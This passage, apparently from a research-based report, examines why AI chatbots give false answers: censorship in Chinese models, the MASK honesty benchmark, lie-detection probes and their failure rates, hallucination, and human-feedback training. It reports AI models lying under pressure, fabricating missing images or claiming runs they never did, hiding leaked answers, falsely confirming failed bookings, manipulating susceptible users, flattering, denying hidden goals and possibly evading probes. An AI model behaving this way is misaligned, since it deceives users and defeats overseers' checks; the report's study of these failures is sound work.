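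| Model | Facts stated | Facts contradicted | Facts left out | Answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 69 → 86 | 22 → 8 | 9 → 6 | 6 → 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 27 → 50 | 44 → 38 | 30 → 13 | 18 → 13 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26 → 92 | 25 → 4 | 49 → 4 | 16 → 7 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41 → 87 | 31 → 7 | 28 → 6 | 20 → 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40 → 67 | 32 → 20 | 28 → 13 | 19 → 8 |

Before the change, DeepSeek's model stated about a quarter of the facts, contradicted a quarter and left out nearly half. Afterwards it stated more than nine tenths. The smaller Qwen model contradicted more facts than it stated before the change, and still contradicted 38% afterwards. No method eliminated false answers in any of the models.

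The starting figures don't describe ordinary use. The researchers picked questions that Qwen3-32B answered badly, and their scoring favoured questions that drew falsehoods over ones the model always refused. Qwen3-32B also stated 69% of the facts at the start partly because it had ten attempts. In a typical single answer it stated 45% of them, and 37% of its answers contradicted at least one fact.

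Refusals and falsehoods didn't always fall together. Casademunt and colleagues tested versions of the Qwen models from which the internal direction associated with refusing had been removed. In the smaller model, refusals fell from 18% of answers to 1%, but the share of answers containing a falsehood rose from 45% to 58%. Some of the rise is expected, because a refusal contains no claims that could be false. Still, the result is clear evidence against the idea that a model will always answer honestly once it stops refusing. In Qwen3-32B, the same change reduced both refusals and falsehoods.

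Instructions also had mixed effects. A system prompt telling Qwen3-32B to be completely honest raised the share of facts in a typical answer from 45% to 57%, but the proportion of answers with a falsehood barely changed. When a prompt told the smaller model to act as a neutral encyclopedia, the proportion of its answers with a falsehood fell from 45% to 36%, but its refusal rate doubled to 35%.

### Suppressed, missing, guessed or added

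The most natural reading of these results is that the weights already contained the facts and training had made the models unlikely to state them. At least three other explanations can each account for part of the evidence.

Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship have removed much material about protests from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on it may have gaps. The invented biography of Liu Xiaobo could come from such a gap. But missing data can't explain a model's failure to give facts that the same weights state correctly under other conditions. Pan and Xu also found that the language of a question mattered much less than where the model came from, and that the difference between Chinese and foreign models shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. Missing data is still a good explanation for some of the facts the researchers never recovered, especially from the smaller Qwen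 model, which may know less.

Guessing is harder to rule out. Some of the facts are easy to guess. Candles are on the list of symbols that people use to remember Tiananmen, and people light candles for the dead almost everywhere. "Tank Man", from the same list, is much harder to guess. The pooled score is also generous, because a fact that appears once in ten answers counts as stated if the model never contradicts it. However, a model that was guessing more freely should have made more errors, and DeepSeek's model made fewer. In single answers, it went from stating 15% of the facts to 74%, while the share of answers with a falsehood fell from 38% to 13%. A useful further control would be to ask about invented massacres and arrests and see whether the same method makes a model confirm those too.

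Retraining can add information to a model as well as make existing information accessible. The American company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts about roughly 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues reported that it showed none of R1's censorship on their 10,030 questions. This is little evidence of what information R1 already contained, because the retraining covered the subjects in the test. Retraining also didn't guarantee accuracy. In one answer, R1-1776 wrongly called the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader at Tiananmen, whereas an answer drawn from the original R1 described his career more accurately.

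Casademunt and colleagues avoided this problem. Their 16 examples changed no weights, and when they did retrain a model to be more honest, they used material unrelated to the censored subjects. That retraining raised the smaller Qwen model's pooled score from 26% of the facts to 73%. They also found that training material written by the censored models generally worked better than material from Western models, so the retrained model probably didn't learn the facts from a Western one. The study's standard of truth is more open to challenge, because American models supplied the facts used for scoring and judged the answers. Any mistake those models share would go unnoticed.

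There is also evidence that the models can detect their own false answers. The researchers showed Qwen3-32B its earlier answers as though another model had written them. It flagged 81% of the untruthful answers as false and 8% of the truthful ones. Asking the model directly whether its last answer was inaccurate worked less well. The smaller Qwen model reported inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

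This and the recovered facts are enough to call many of the false answers lies, because they contradict other answers the model gives. It is less clear which stage of training is responsible. A model trained on both Chinese state media and foreign reporting has learned two accounts of 1989, and might favour the official one in some contexts without any training to censor. Two findings suggest that later training is responsible. V3 censored far less than R1. Casademunt and colleagues also found that retraining Qwen on ordinary chat data, with no emphasis on honesty, made it more truthful, perhaps by undoing part of its censorship training.

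## Telling a lie from a mistake

Suppose the response record and a with-and-without comparison have traced the false claim "Castor beans are harmless" to a model's weights. Whether the claim is a lie or a mistake still depends on what the model takes to be true. One way to find out is to try to recover the correct fact from the model, as was done with censored facts in Chinese models. This method also works on subjects that no government censors.

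### Belief, pressure and comparison

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turned the method into a standard test. Earlier measures of honesty mostly counted correct answers to factual questions, so models with more knowledge scored as more honest. MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, scores honesty and accuracy separately. Each of its roughly 1,500 examples includes a proposition with a blank to fill, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was or was not above 5%, and the correct answer.

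For example, a pressure prompt might give the model a reason to call castor beans harmless by making it the assistant at a garden centre with a nervous customer and a large stock of castor plants. In separate conversations without that pressure, the tester asks three times whether castor beans are poisonous. Because this is a yes-or-no proposition, the tester also asks two indirect questions, such as whether a nursery school should grow the plant. If the neutral answers disagree, the tester records that the model has no belief on the matter.

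Another language model then reduces each reply to "poisonous", "not poisonous" or no clear claim, and ordinary software compares the results. Let S be the model's statement under pressure, B the belief it gives under neutral questioning, and T the truth. The model has lied if S ≠ B, and it is inaccurate if B ≠ T. Its honesty score is

1 − P(lie),

where P(lie) is the share of all examples on which it lied. The accuracy score ignores the pressured statement altogether.

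| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Accuracy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous | Poisonous | Accurate | Honest |
| Poisonous | Harmless | Accurate | Lie |
| Harmless | Harmless | Inaccurate | Honest |
| Harmless | Poisonous | Inaccurate | Lie |
| Poisonous | "Every plant has its charms" | Accurate | Evasion, not a lie |
| Inconsistent | Anything | No belief | Not a lie |

If a model wrongly believes castor beans are harmless but calls them poisonous under pressure, it has lied, even though its statement is true. Evasion and misleading omissions don't count as lying, so a model that dodged every pressured question would get a perfect honesty score. When Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated result 86.4% of the time, so small differences between models deserve some caution.

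*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the six kinds of pressure used in MASK's examples. Some give the model a reason to deny a well-known fact, hide a fact stated in its instructions or stand by a falsehood it told earlier. Others are requests to invent statistics, continue a misleading draft or write disinformation. In some of these cases the user has asked for the falsehood, and the people it might deceive are those who read it later. A MASK score therefore combines lying to a user with lying on a user's behalf, and only the first resembles the parent's complaint.

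### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The original results, from March 2025, are now dated, but they established that greater knowledge doesn't make a model more honest. Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of the examples, DeepSeek-V3 on 53.5%, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. None of the leading models gave a plainly honest answer more than 46% of the time, although the more capable ones were usually accurate on over 70% of the propositions. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and less honest (−0.60). Ignorance can't explain this pattern, because if it did, the most knowledgeable models would have made the fewest false statements.

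Anthropic tests its own models on the public part of MASK. Claude Mythos 5 lied less often than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but more often than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. These figures exclude the 500 examples that Ren and colleagues keep private to check whether developers have fitted their models to the public ones.

Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, did worse than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the decline to system prompts that asked the model to make false claims, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. The model's chain of thought identified the claims as false, but it made them anyway, partly because of the prompt and partly because it judged the request "low-harm".

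The model had written down that these statements were false, so we can tell they weren't mistakes without using a probe. The prompts partly caused them, but earlier Claude models resisted the same test more often, so the difference between models came from the weights. The harm depends on who reads the result. A novelist who asks for a conspiracy theorist's speech isn't deceived, but a website visitor may be if the site's chatbot has hidden instructions to promote the theory.

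Without that pressure, Mythos 5.1 looked better. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, it was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task, flatter users or misreport its inputs. But in coding tasks where the solution had leaked into the files, it used the leaked answer without telling the user in 70.1% of cases. MASK would miss this, because leaving out where an answer came from isn't a false statement.

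Anthropic also tests whether a model contradicts itself without being given a persona or told to lie. It asks the model directly whether some invented thing exists, and separately asks a question that assumes it does. For example, ricin has no antidote. If a model says so when asked, but recommends a dose when a parent writes "How much of the ricin antidote should I give her?", it has accepted a premise it rejects elsewhere. Anthropic treats this as dishonesty. Opus 4.8 rejected false premises most consistently, followed by Mythos 5.

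### How a probe works

All these tests depend on the model answering truthfully in at least one conversation. A model that concealed a fact in every conversation would pass them, so researchers also look for signs of lying in its activations.

The simplest tool is a linear probe. Researchers collect answers that they have reason to label as lies or as honest, run the model on each, and record its activations at a chosen layer and token as a list of numbers, h. In the version that *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses as its baseline, the probe computes

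P(lie | h) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The list w holds one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts them until known lies get values near 1 and honest answers get values near 0. The language model's own weights don't change.

This example uses two activations, though a real model has thousands at each layer. Let w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. If one answer gives h = (1.5, 0.5), then w · h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88. If another gives h = (0.5, 1), the sum is −0.5 and the score is about 0.38. To choose a threshold, researchers can run the probe on many ordinary replies and find the score that only 1% of them exceed. If that score is 0.80, the probe flags the first answer but not the second.

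How well a probe can tell a lie from a mistake depends heavily on how its training examples are labelled. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, asked models which country a famous city is in. Different system prompts told the model to be honest, to lie and later confess, or to lie and keep lying. The researchers kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under neutral wording, then asked it whether it had lied in its last message. They trained a probe on the activations at the model's "yes" or "no". Some of the models that lied were told to confess and others to deny it, so the probe can't succeed just by learning which word the model chose.

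### Detection rates and false alarms

Probes like this do well when a prompt has told the model to lie. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it does not flag. Random guessing scores 0.5. On prompted lies, their own probe had a median of 0.81 and the older Apollo probe had 0.85.

The lies that matter most to someone investigating a deployed chatbot come from training. To imitate such lies, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One had learned to believe that the user was a woman. It used the feminine form of the verb when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On models like this one, the Apollo probe fell to 0.52, little better than chance, and the new probe to 0.65. A language model that read the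 chain of thought scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had used the chain of thought to confirm that the model held the hidden belief.

Published accuracy figures can also be wrong. The Apollo probe's developers reported that it caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After correcting it, they got 73.2%.

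In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report much better results with more data and a larger probe. They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model should know is false, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the conversation. Their most flexible probe is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and from every token of the last exchange, whereas a linear probe uses a single list of activations. They then tested this probe on models with hidden goals, whose lies contradict nothing in the transcript.

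In one test, two models each denied having a particular goal, and one of them was lying. With the chains of thought removed, nothing in the text distinguished the two, but the probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones.

If an investigator had a detector with those rates for the parent's chatbot, an alarm would multiply the odds that the answer was a lie by 0.94/0.03, or about 31. If the chance of a lie was 10% based on other evidence, an alarm would raise it to about 78%. If the chance was 1%, an alarm would raise it to only about 24%, and a mistake would still be the more likely explanation.

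The detector wouldn't always work that well. Hollinsworth and colleagues report its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, for eight models with hidden goals. It was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two that had secret beliefs about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that had learned to underperform at mathematics. The median was 0.908. On closely related models, both probes that Cooney and colleagues tested had reached 0.75.

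A simpler method, which doesn't require training a probe, did just as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to an admission and a denial. The median AUC was 0.913. This can work even if a model denies lying every time, because it may still give "no, I wasn't truthful" a slightly higher probability after a lie than after an honest answer. Developers can see these probabilities, but ordinary users can't.

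Both research groups kept only the examples in which the chain of thought supported the label, so their figures may be too optimistic for lies that the chain of thought doesn't reveal. Reinforcement learning against a detector might teach models to evade these probes, and neither group tested models that had learned to do so.

### A picture that wasn't there

Anthropic has used a different tool, called a natural language autoencoder, on its own models. It converts a model's activations at a given token into a short description in English. Unlike a probe, which scores one property chosen in advance, it can describe something nobody was looking for.

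During the behavioural audit of Mythos 5, a user asked about an image that had been replaced with a placeholder. The model described the missing image in detail and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations at those words repeatedly referred to the model fabricating. Anthropic presents this as a case of the model knowingly making something up.

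There was no picture, so the model can't have held a belief about what it showed. But the model apparently represented correctly that it had no image, and its answer implied that it could see one. We can't tell from the rates given earlier alone whether Mythos 5 is confused or bluffing when it invents a tool's output or a missing attachment. This case suggests that some of the inventions are bluffs.

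Anthropic found something similar in an early version of Mythos 5.1. In a session where it couldn't run code, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that the second version won decisively "in my runs". The autoencoder's descriptions at that point included the statement that the model "never actually ran it in the session". In the same review, Anthropic also found that the model sometimes omitted a warning that its activations seemed to mark as important. That would be internal evidence of the kind of misleading omission that MASK doesn't measure.

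Anthropic warns that the autoencoder can hallucinate, and that its descriptions show at most that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that the concept influenced the answer. The examples also came from transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how often the model knowingly fabricates. A useful control would be to run the autoencoder on accurate descriptions of real images and count how often it mentions fabrication. The game case is the more convincing of the two because the conversation established that the model had no way to run code. Its claim about "my runs" therefore contradicts information the model had, regardless of what the autoencoder reported.

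### Role-play, tone and changed beliefs

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers often don't know whether their examples of lying are really lies. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in character, with stage directions about its "ramrod straight" posture, and assured the President that the documents were safe. This is a lie under MASK's rules, but Smith and colleagues think it looks more like fiction, which an author can write without trying to deceive anyone.

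Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether MASK's system prompts looked like ones they would meet in real use. The larger, newer models mostly found them unconvincing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. The researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have prompted this suspicion. But if a model treats a test as a game, its score may not predict how it will respond to a real user, such as a worried parent.

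Ren and colleagues tried to exclude obvious role-play when they collected the prompts. They also followed up GPT-4o's answers with a message designed to release it from its persona, and asked whether its previous statement had been true. Its replies agreed with MASK's labels 83.6% of the time. The model could therefore still identify the truth after the performance, but so could an actor, so this doesn't settle whether the model meant to deceive. Its intent matters less for tracing the source of a false answer than for predicting what the model will do when no prompt invites a performance. A parent who reads "Castor beans are harmless" is misled whether the model was deceiving or playing a reassuring character, and in both cases the model had the correct information and didn't give it.

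A probe may also respond to the subject or tone of an answer. If most of the lies in its training data sound defensive, it may learn to detect defensiveness instead of lying. The Apollo probe's accuracy fell sharply outside the kind of lies it was built on, which is consistent with this. The two identical denials are good evidence that the newer probe doesn't have this problem, since their subject and tone were the same. But they came from two different models, and the probe might have picked up some other difference between the models.

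Another experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues rules out that possibility. They chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint designed to draw it away from that answer. They repeated each hinted question up to 16 times and found cases where the same model, given the same prompt, sometimes answered according to its belief and sometimes against it. In the larger models, the probe distinguished the two kinds of answer almost perfectly. However, the probe could still be detecting that the model has followed a hint, which is related to lying but not quite the same thing.

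The hardest objection is that a prompt may change what the model believes. MASK assumes that a belief the model expresses under neutral questioning persists in the pressured conversation, but Smith and colleagues found a case where this seems to fail. When they told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, they had great difficulty getting the model to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed about itself, so its claim to be Qwen was false but sincere.

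Hollinsworth and colleagues produced a similar effect within a single set of weights. They trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally towards users of the free service. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials when they followed the system prompt for business customers, and 2% of the same denials when they followed the one for free users. The researchers suggest that the model's free-tier persona doesn't "believe" it has the goal. They may be right, but a probe that had failed would give the same result. Cooney and colleagues point out that the problem is circular, because researchers already need some way of detecting the lie to prove that a model holds the belief it denies.

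MASK asks the neutral question several ways to guard against answers that depend on the wording. Larger models pass its consistency checks more often, but passing doesn't show that the belief persists under pressure. For the health assistant, a better comparison would delete only the instruction to keep parents calm. Another good check is to look for behaviour that depends on the belief, like the feminine verb in the French translation. If the model calls castor beans harmless but leaves them out of a list of toddler-safe plants in the same conversation, its belief that they are dangerous probably hasn't changed.

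A model's chain of thought can leave out what influenced its answer, as Young's experiments with hints showed. Smith and colleagues add that if researchers label answers as deceptive only when the reasoning reveals the deception, their detectors will work only on models whose reasoning reveals it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning when told to, which makes the absence of an admission less reassuring. But if a model calls a claim false in its chain of thought and then asserts it in its answer, it has contradicted itself, even if the rest of the reasoning is incomplete. An investigator can therefore use the reasoning to support a finding that the model lied, but shouldn't clear the model because its reasoning shows no sign of deception.

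### Guessing

Many false answers do not contradict anything the model has learned. Researchers call plausible inventions of this kind hallucinations, and they range from wrong dates to academic papers that do not exist.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain hallucination as guessing. If a model can't distinguish true statements on a subject from false ones, learning to imitate its training data will make it produce both. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise their models to do well on tests, and that most tests reward guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists well-known examples, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, that mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

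The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a model's best guess has a probability p of being correct. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so even a guess with a 5% chance is worth making. If the test also takes away a point for each wrong answer, the average becomes

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is positive only when p is above 0.5. A model that is 20% sure would gain 0.2 points by guessing on the usual kind of test and lose 0.6 on this one.

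Anthropic reports scores of this second kind. It says Opus 4.8 improved its score mainly by declining to answer when unsure, while Mythos 5 improved by getting more answers right. On three of four factual tests, Opus 4.8 gave fewer wrong answers than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 declines even less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers, but its net score is nearly the same. A company that wanted fewer confident falsehoods would have to subtract more than one point for each.

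Kalai and colleagues' argument explains why a model would attempt an answer it doesn't know, and Anthropic links Mythos 5's inventions about missing inputs to the same tendency. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists this explanation of hallucination alongside two others: a mathematical proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input, and the effect of human raters who prefer answers that agree with them. These explanations are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Changing how tests are marked could reduce guessing, but it would not change a limit that applies to every model.

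Asking a model the same question repeatedly can often distinguish a guess from a lie. If a model has said that castor beans are harmless, an engineer can ask it twenty times, neutrally and in new conversations, which poison they contain. If it names ricin every time, its claim that the beans are harmless wasn't a guess. If it names ricin, solanine and cyanide at different times, it probably doesn't know. If it consistently says that they contain no poison, it has learned something false, and the remedy is better information.

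A guess can deceive without being a lie. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models are fairly good at estimating whether their own answers are correct, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. If a chatbot estimates that its answer about castor beans has a 30% chance of being correct but states it as fact, it hasn't lied, because it has no settled belief to contradict. But the parent will think the chatbot knows the answer, and if training rewarded the confident tone, that false impression is deception in the sense used here.

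## Dishonesty learned from human approval and safety training

Training on human approval can teach a model to mislead people, much as tests can teach it to guess. Raters reward answers that seem right and that they like, because those are the qualities they can see. A convincing false answer can therefore get a higher rating than a true one they don't want to hear.

Suppose raters judge two answers to the castor bean question (the numbers are invented). Answer T is true and says the beans are very poisonous. It alarms people, and 60% of raters approve of it. Answer F says the beans are harmless. Nobody who spots the error approves of F, but 90% of the other raters do. If a share q of raters spot the error, F's approval rate is

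0.9 × (1 − q).

If 20% of raters spot it, F gets 72% and beats T. F loses only if more than a third of them do.

Training turns this lead into behaviour. With the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, the theoretical best result gives each answer a new probability proportional to

old probability × e^(reward/β),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. If the reward is the approval rate and β is 0.05, F's 12-point lead multiplies its odds against T by e^2.4, or about 11. A model that gave F 10% of the time before training would give it 55% of the time afterwards. If half the raters spotted the error, F's approval would be only 45%, and the same training would cut F from 10% to about half a percent. Human feedback can therefore make a model more honest on questions that raters can check and less honest on questions they can't.

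### Raters who approved wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Their models had about 7 billion weights each, small by current standards. One model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Another wrote short programs.

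The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward based on people's judgments of arguments about passages of text, and once with a reward based on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programming, a pilot study showed that people checked each program with only 2.4 simple tests on average. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of the about 34 tests for its problem. They did not intend any of these rewards to encourage deception.

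Next, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. They saw outputs from before and after the training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judged arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
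| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models hardly became more accurate in any of the three cases. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise came from more convincing wrong outputs rather than a different mix of problems. In the first row, people ended up judging less accurately than if they had tossed a coin.

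After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. The programs became harder to read, and simple tests were less likely to reveal their faults. This is deception in the sense used here because training produced outputs that gave people false beliefs.

It is less clear whether the wrong answers were lies. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code (an AUC of 0.993), but it did no better than chance on their own models. Either the probe measured the wrong signal, or the models didn't represent their answers as wrong. The second is possible because a model can learn which arguments win approval without learning which ones are false.

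The raters' time limits also matter, since they would presumably catch more errors with an hour to read the passage. But a parent with a frightened child has no more time than the raters did, and knows less about poisons than they could learn from the passage.

### Manipulation aimed at susceptible users

Companies also collect ratings from their users, who may reveal a lot about themselves in a conversation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model can learn from such ratings. The researchers started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model towards the liked conversations and away from the disliked ones, then repeated the process with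 new conversations.

In one setting, the model tried to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to rate the model poorly when it mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. At other times it asked whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, or kept requesting details as if nothing had gone wrong. The false confirmation is a lie in the strict sense, because it contradicts the error message in the model's input.

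In another setting, which imitated therapy, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. After training, the model encouraged the harmful behaviour in these users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It also learned to target them when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

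This model scored the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. If all 300 test messages to the parent's chatbot came from a calm, independent-sounding parent, an investigator could likewise miss a falsehood that the model tells only to anxious parents who say they trust it completely.

Adding ordinary safety examples improved the models' test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from learning to falsely claim success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, because the training still rewarded avoiding bad news.

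When Williams and colleagues let the trained therapy model reason privately before answering, its reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although they had not trained it on such reasoning. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", but the reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

The study's main weakness is that language models simulated all the users. Williams and colleagues say that the ratings don't represent real feedback in every setting. They also say that one setting, where users had good experiences after taking the model's harmful advice, was unrealistic. They found similar changes in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion weights. Their conclusion requires only that a small minority of real users sometimes reward bad answers, which is plausible. But the experiment can't show how often a commercial chatbot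 has learned to exploit such users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial case followed on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the user ratings had probably made sycophancy worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes the company's earlier admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the answers had become "overly supportive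 but disingenuous".

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. The approval ratings were unlikely to reveal the problem, since users tend to rate agreeable answers highly.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. The next day it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The flattery appeared with the new weights and stopped when they were withdrawn, and OpenAI's account doesn't mention a classifier or router playing any part. A user who blamed a safety filter would have been wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised changes to both the training and the system prompts.

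The episode is good evidence that the problem was in the weights and weaker evidence that user ratings caused it. To isolate the effect of the ratings, OpenAI would have had to compare two models trained identically except that one lacked the rating signal. OpenAI's account also doesn't include how often the model gave misleading answers before or after the update. Some of the flattery may have been only annoying, but a chatbot that tells someone a false suspicion is well founded has deceived them.

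### Summaries that reverse their source

Safety training usually aims to make a model more careful, but it could also cause deception. For example, a model trained not to spread harmful claims might also misreport texts that contain them. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models to summarise documents in one sentence.

They wrote 940 pairs of documents. The two documents in a pair were identical except for the central claim, which each presented as the conclusion of a large study. For example, one said that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other said they should sleep on their stomachs. A faithful summary reports the document's claim whether or not it is true. (Researchers use "faithful" here for accuracy about a source, not for accuracy about a model's own reasons.) A summary still counts as faithful if it reports the claim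 and separately warns that it is wrong. For each model, the researchers calculated

gap = F₁ − F₂,

where F₁ is the percentage of faithful summaries when the document's claim fits what the model has learned, and F₂ is the percentage when the claim conflicts with it.

All 22 models tested had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Nearly all summaries were faithful when the claim fitted, so the models could do the task. On 306 pairs about contested subjects, such as immigration policy, the gap was close to zero.

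The gap combines very different kinds of failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, but on documents with false or prejudiced claims about safety-related topics, it openly refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim only 1.3% of the time. Tulu-3 is a family of models with published training data. Its 70-billion-parameter version silently reversed 6.2% of these claims when it had only learned to imitate example answers, and 46.9% after preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Hedged summaries rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%. Preference training had mostly replaced faithful summaries with false ones that gave the reader no warning.

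Zahraei and colleagues ran the open models on their own machines, so no company's classifier could have altered the summaries. They reached Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 through outside services, so those results could reflect the models themselves or anything the services may have added.

### What removing the safety examples changed

The gap grew during training, but the models learned many other things at the same time, so safety examples may not have caused it. To test this, Zahraei and colleagues trained their own models from Llama-3.1-8B, which had only been pretrained, using the public Tulu-3 data and method. They trained one version on the full data and another without the examples of safety behaviour.

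To find those examples, the researchers used another language model to check each training conversation for refusals, warnings, moral or legal arguments, redirection to safer alternatives, and softened wording. The check covered the assistant's behaviour, not the subject, so a plain factual answer about a dangerous topic could stay. The researchers kept only the conversations confidently labelled free of safety behaviour, then repeated some at random to restore the original amount of data. They kept the training settings the same. After preference training, the trained model scored 80.1 on a set of safety tests with the full data and 48.4 with the filtered data.

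The effect on the summaries was much smaller. This table gives the gaps in percentage points.

| Training stage and data | Safety topics | Facts and mathematics | Contested subjects | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, full data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| Imitation, filtered data | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| Preference training, full data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| Preference training, filtered data | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

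After preference training, removing the safety examples reduced the gap on safety topics by 7.5 points, or about a fifth. This suggests that safety training is more a contributing cause of unfaithfulness on these topics than "a primary driver," the term Zahraei and colleagues use. The overall gap fell by only 1.6 points, partly because the gap on facts and mathematics grew.

Some of these changes may be due to chance. There were 386 pairs on safety topics, and the gap of about 40 points implies that roughly 60% of the summaries of conflicting documents were faithful. Using the formula from the health assistant example, the 95% margin for a difference between two such rates is about 7 points either way. The fall of 7.5 points is just outside that margin, and the fall of 2.2 points at the imitation stage is well inside the margin for that stage. A paired analysis could narrow these margins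 because both models summarised the same documents. But training a model twice on the same data can also give different results, and the table has only one model for each combination of stage and data. Repeating the training several times would make the estimate much firmer.

A large gap also remained on facts and mathematics, which have nothing to do with safety. If a document says that the Sun orbits the Earth, a model may report that the document says the opposite, because training has taught the model to produce true statements. Preference training added 12.1 points to the overall gap with the full data and 11.5 points with the safety examples removed, so most of the growth came from something else in the preference training.

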